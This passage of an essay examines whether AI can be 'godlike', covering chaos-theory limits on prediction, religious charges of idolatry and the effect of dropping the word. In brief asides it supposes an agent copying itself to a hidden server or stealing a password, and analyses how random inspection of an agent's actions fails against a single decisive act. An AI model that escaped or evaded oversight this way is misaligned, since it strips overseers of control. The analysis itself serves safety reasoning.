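Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on religion or history, that nobody can adequately test a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers test a product against a specification, such as a bridge's maximum load or the defined list of patients a triage system must rank, and nobody can write one for such a system. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks. This is a serious point about safety, and many researchers who fear superintelligence would agree with it, although Gebru and Torres regard those researchers as part of the problem.

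### What weather forecasters can't know

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces acting on it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) suspect that people who talk about superintelligence often have something like this in mind. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, they use chaos theory to argue that no such intellect could exist.

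A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days, an initial error *e* reaches a size *E*, at which the forecast is useless, after

T = d × log₂(E ÷ e)

In an invented case, the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it may be wrong by 3.2 degrees. That is five doublings, so she can forecast ten days ahead. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add about ten doublings and let her forecast about 30 days ahead, and instruments a million times more precise would extend that to about 50. Each additional day requires a larger increase in precision than the last, and perfect measurements, which would remove the limit, are physically impossible.

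The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this formula suggests, because errors in small swirls of air grow much faster than errors in large storms. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of detailed forecasts at about ten days, after which the average weather for that place and date is a better guide. Their source is a 2012 book, and forecasters have extended the range a little since then. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington reported that an AI weather model could beat the averages for more than 30 days if they adjusted its starting data. They chose the adjustments using records of the weather that followed, so nobody could have made those forecasts at the time. Detailed forecasts may therefore be possible further ahead than meteorologists believed, but not indefinitely.

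AI faces other limits besides chaos. No amount of intelligence will reveal an allergy that a patient never mentioned and nobody recorded. If a cancer drug is supposed to keep people alive for five years, a trial that confirms this directly takes at least five years. Signals can't travel faster than light, and every computer needs energy and gives off heat. These limits rule out omniscience and omnipotence in the strict sense, so no machine could literally be a god.

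These limits still leave room for AI to become far more capable than humans. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nothing in physics suggests that evolution found the best possible use of that power. One reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson on LessWrong imagined an AI that could match ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed. Such an AI could not predict rain a year ahead, but it would still outclass every institution on Earth.

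Power also doesn't require prediction. Another reader returned to the original essay's example of pinball. The ball's path is chaotic, but an expert keeps it in the part of the table where the flippers can control it. People similarly deal with unpredictable weather by building roofs. In the 19th century, hunters reduced North America's bison from tens of millions to a few hundred, though they couldn't have predicted where a given animal would be in a month.

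Loss of control requires even less. People lose control when a system is ahead of its overseers on the one thing that matters, even if it is very bad at almost everything else. The hospital's triage system doesn't predict anything beyond the next few hours, and an agent that copies itself to a hidden server has to know about only that server.

The limits undermine one version of the worry, in which a superintelligence foresees every countermeasure and so makes all safeguards pointless. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a machine to manipulate people precisely over a long period. They admit that nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects what a person does. Their critics fairly reply that con artists can manipulate people without modelling their neurons.

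People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If reviewers inspect a randomly chosen 5% of an agent's actions, an agent that needs to take 100 forbidden actions has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding inspection every time (0.95¹⁰⁰), however intelligent it is. This holds only if the agent cannot read or influence the random choice and the reviewers can recognise a forbidden action. An agent that needs only one such action would escape inspection 95% of the time, so random inspection offers little protection against a single decisive act.

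### The charge of idolatry

Religious critics object to people treating a machine as though it had godlike powers, and care little whether it could really have them. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the blogger religionprof (2026) worries less that AI will become sentient and rebel than that people "will treat the work of their hands as divine".

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education, makes this charge. According to Missio Dei, a Catholic website, the note describes people who have lost touch with the transcendent and are tempted to look to AI for meaning. In a passage quoted by Aleteia (2025), it warns that people who turn to AI as something greater than themselves risk creating a substitute for God, but end up worshipping "humanity itself", which becomes enslaved to its own work. The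 reasoning is that people design AI, train it on what others have written, and keep it running. Lanier doesn't mention sin, but he also thinks that people who marvel at the machine are looking at other people's work without recognising it.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a more authoritative kind of document. It opens by presenting humanity with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. According to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), Leo wants to "disarm" AI, meaning freeing it from military and economic competition and "preventing it from dominating humanity". He also warned that people who hand decisions to machines may rely on them too much and lose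 some of their own judgment.

A safety researcher could have written much of this, and one was on stage when Leo presented it. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, told the audience that commercial concerns, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition can conflict with doing the right thing. Ball might reply that appearing beside the pope is good publicity for a company that wants to look ethical. Still, Olah publicly conceded that his own industry is subject to the motives critics accuse it of. The enslavement the Vatican describes also resembles passive loss of control, since in both cases people end up serving something they made and could once have changed.

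The two groups disagree about what AI is. *Old and new*, an article in the Catholic newspaper The Boston Pilot, quotes the Vatican's view that AI can perform tasks but lacks "the ability to think", and that people should regard it as a tool. A safety researcher would worry that this makes AI sound too easy to control. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because by thinking the Vatican means a grasp of truth and goodness that involves the body and the heart. An AI agent could lack all of that and still steal a password. But someone who remembers only that AI is a tool may expect it to stay where its owner put it.

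Safety researchers and religious critics also disagree about when the problem would be over. Suppose the hospital's system became perfectly reliable, and independent inspectors confirmed this every week. A safety researcher could then be content to let the nurses follow it. A religious critic would still accuse a nurse of idolatry if she asked it what her life was for and accepted the answer as final, even if the answer was kind and sensible. In the critic's view, she has given the machine a place that belongs to God, and better engineering can't correct that. An atheist can reject this reason and still think she should answer such a question herself.

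Many Hindus worship before images that craftsmen carved and priests consecrated, so any objection they have to treating AI as divine can't rest only on the fact that people made it. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh and found that several judged uses of AI on other grounds. One man, aged 29, approved of using AI to picture a deity for meditation, because not everybody can paint, but objected to chatbots in which the god Krishna supposedly answers questions. He said that an encounter with a deity comes after years of discipline and devotion, and that producing one on demand "borders on blasphemy".

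Another man said he and his friends used to laugh at invented quotations from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, which they called the "Instagram Gita". Now that AI videos show Krishna speaking the false lines in a realistic voice, laughing at them feels to him like laughing at the god. That makes a false teaching harder to challenge, which is a practical danger as well as a religious one. A third participant had seen videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatened years of bad luck to anyone who didn't share them.

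Das and colleagues studied only fifteen people, some of whom they found through their own social networks, so the sample can't represent Hinduism. Several participants also valued AI for the access it gave them. One man used it to ask about scriptures that caste rules forbid him to touch. He was getting around a human authority, which suggests that turning to a machine doesn't always mean submitting to it.

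Religious critics may also be objecting to something fairly rare. Few people worship AI, as far as anyone can tell, and most of those who ask it about faith keep the god they already had. The charge of idolatry fits better if idolatry includes treating anything people have made as the final authority. That definition has to exclude a patient who reasonably trusts a blood test, and the obvious way to do that is to ask whether she would accept evidence that the test was wrong.

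### The worry without the word

Anyone can test how much an argument depends on the word "godlike" by replacing it with a description that someone could check. "Nobody could switch off a godlike AI" sounds almost true by definition, but "Nobody could switch off an AI that completes 16-hour programming tasks" plainly needs evidence about who holds the switch and what the system can reach. The first sentence seems certain only because of the word "godlike", and so do the claim that a godlike AI would see through every safeguard and the assumption that whoever builds one first will rule the world.

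Other parts of the worry still hold when "godlike" is replaced with a plainer description, and some become more convincing. A few unusual users defer to machines they see as godlike, but some experienced radiologists, and quite possibly the reader, stop checking machines that are usually right. The gap between what AI can do and what people can explain doesn't depend on seeing AI as godlike, and neither does the overconfidence of engineers who trust a sandbox.

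The word "godlike" is still useful for describing what some people feel about AI and what some builders want. Some users address a chatbot as a god, and Levandowski's church hoped to build an AI god, so a milder word would be inaccurate. But it is a mistake to treat people's awe as evidence of what the machine is like.
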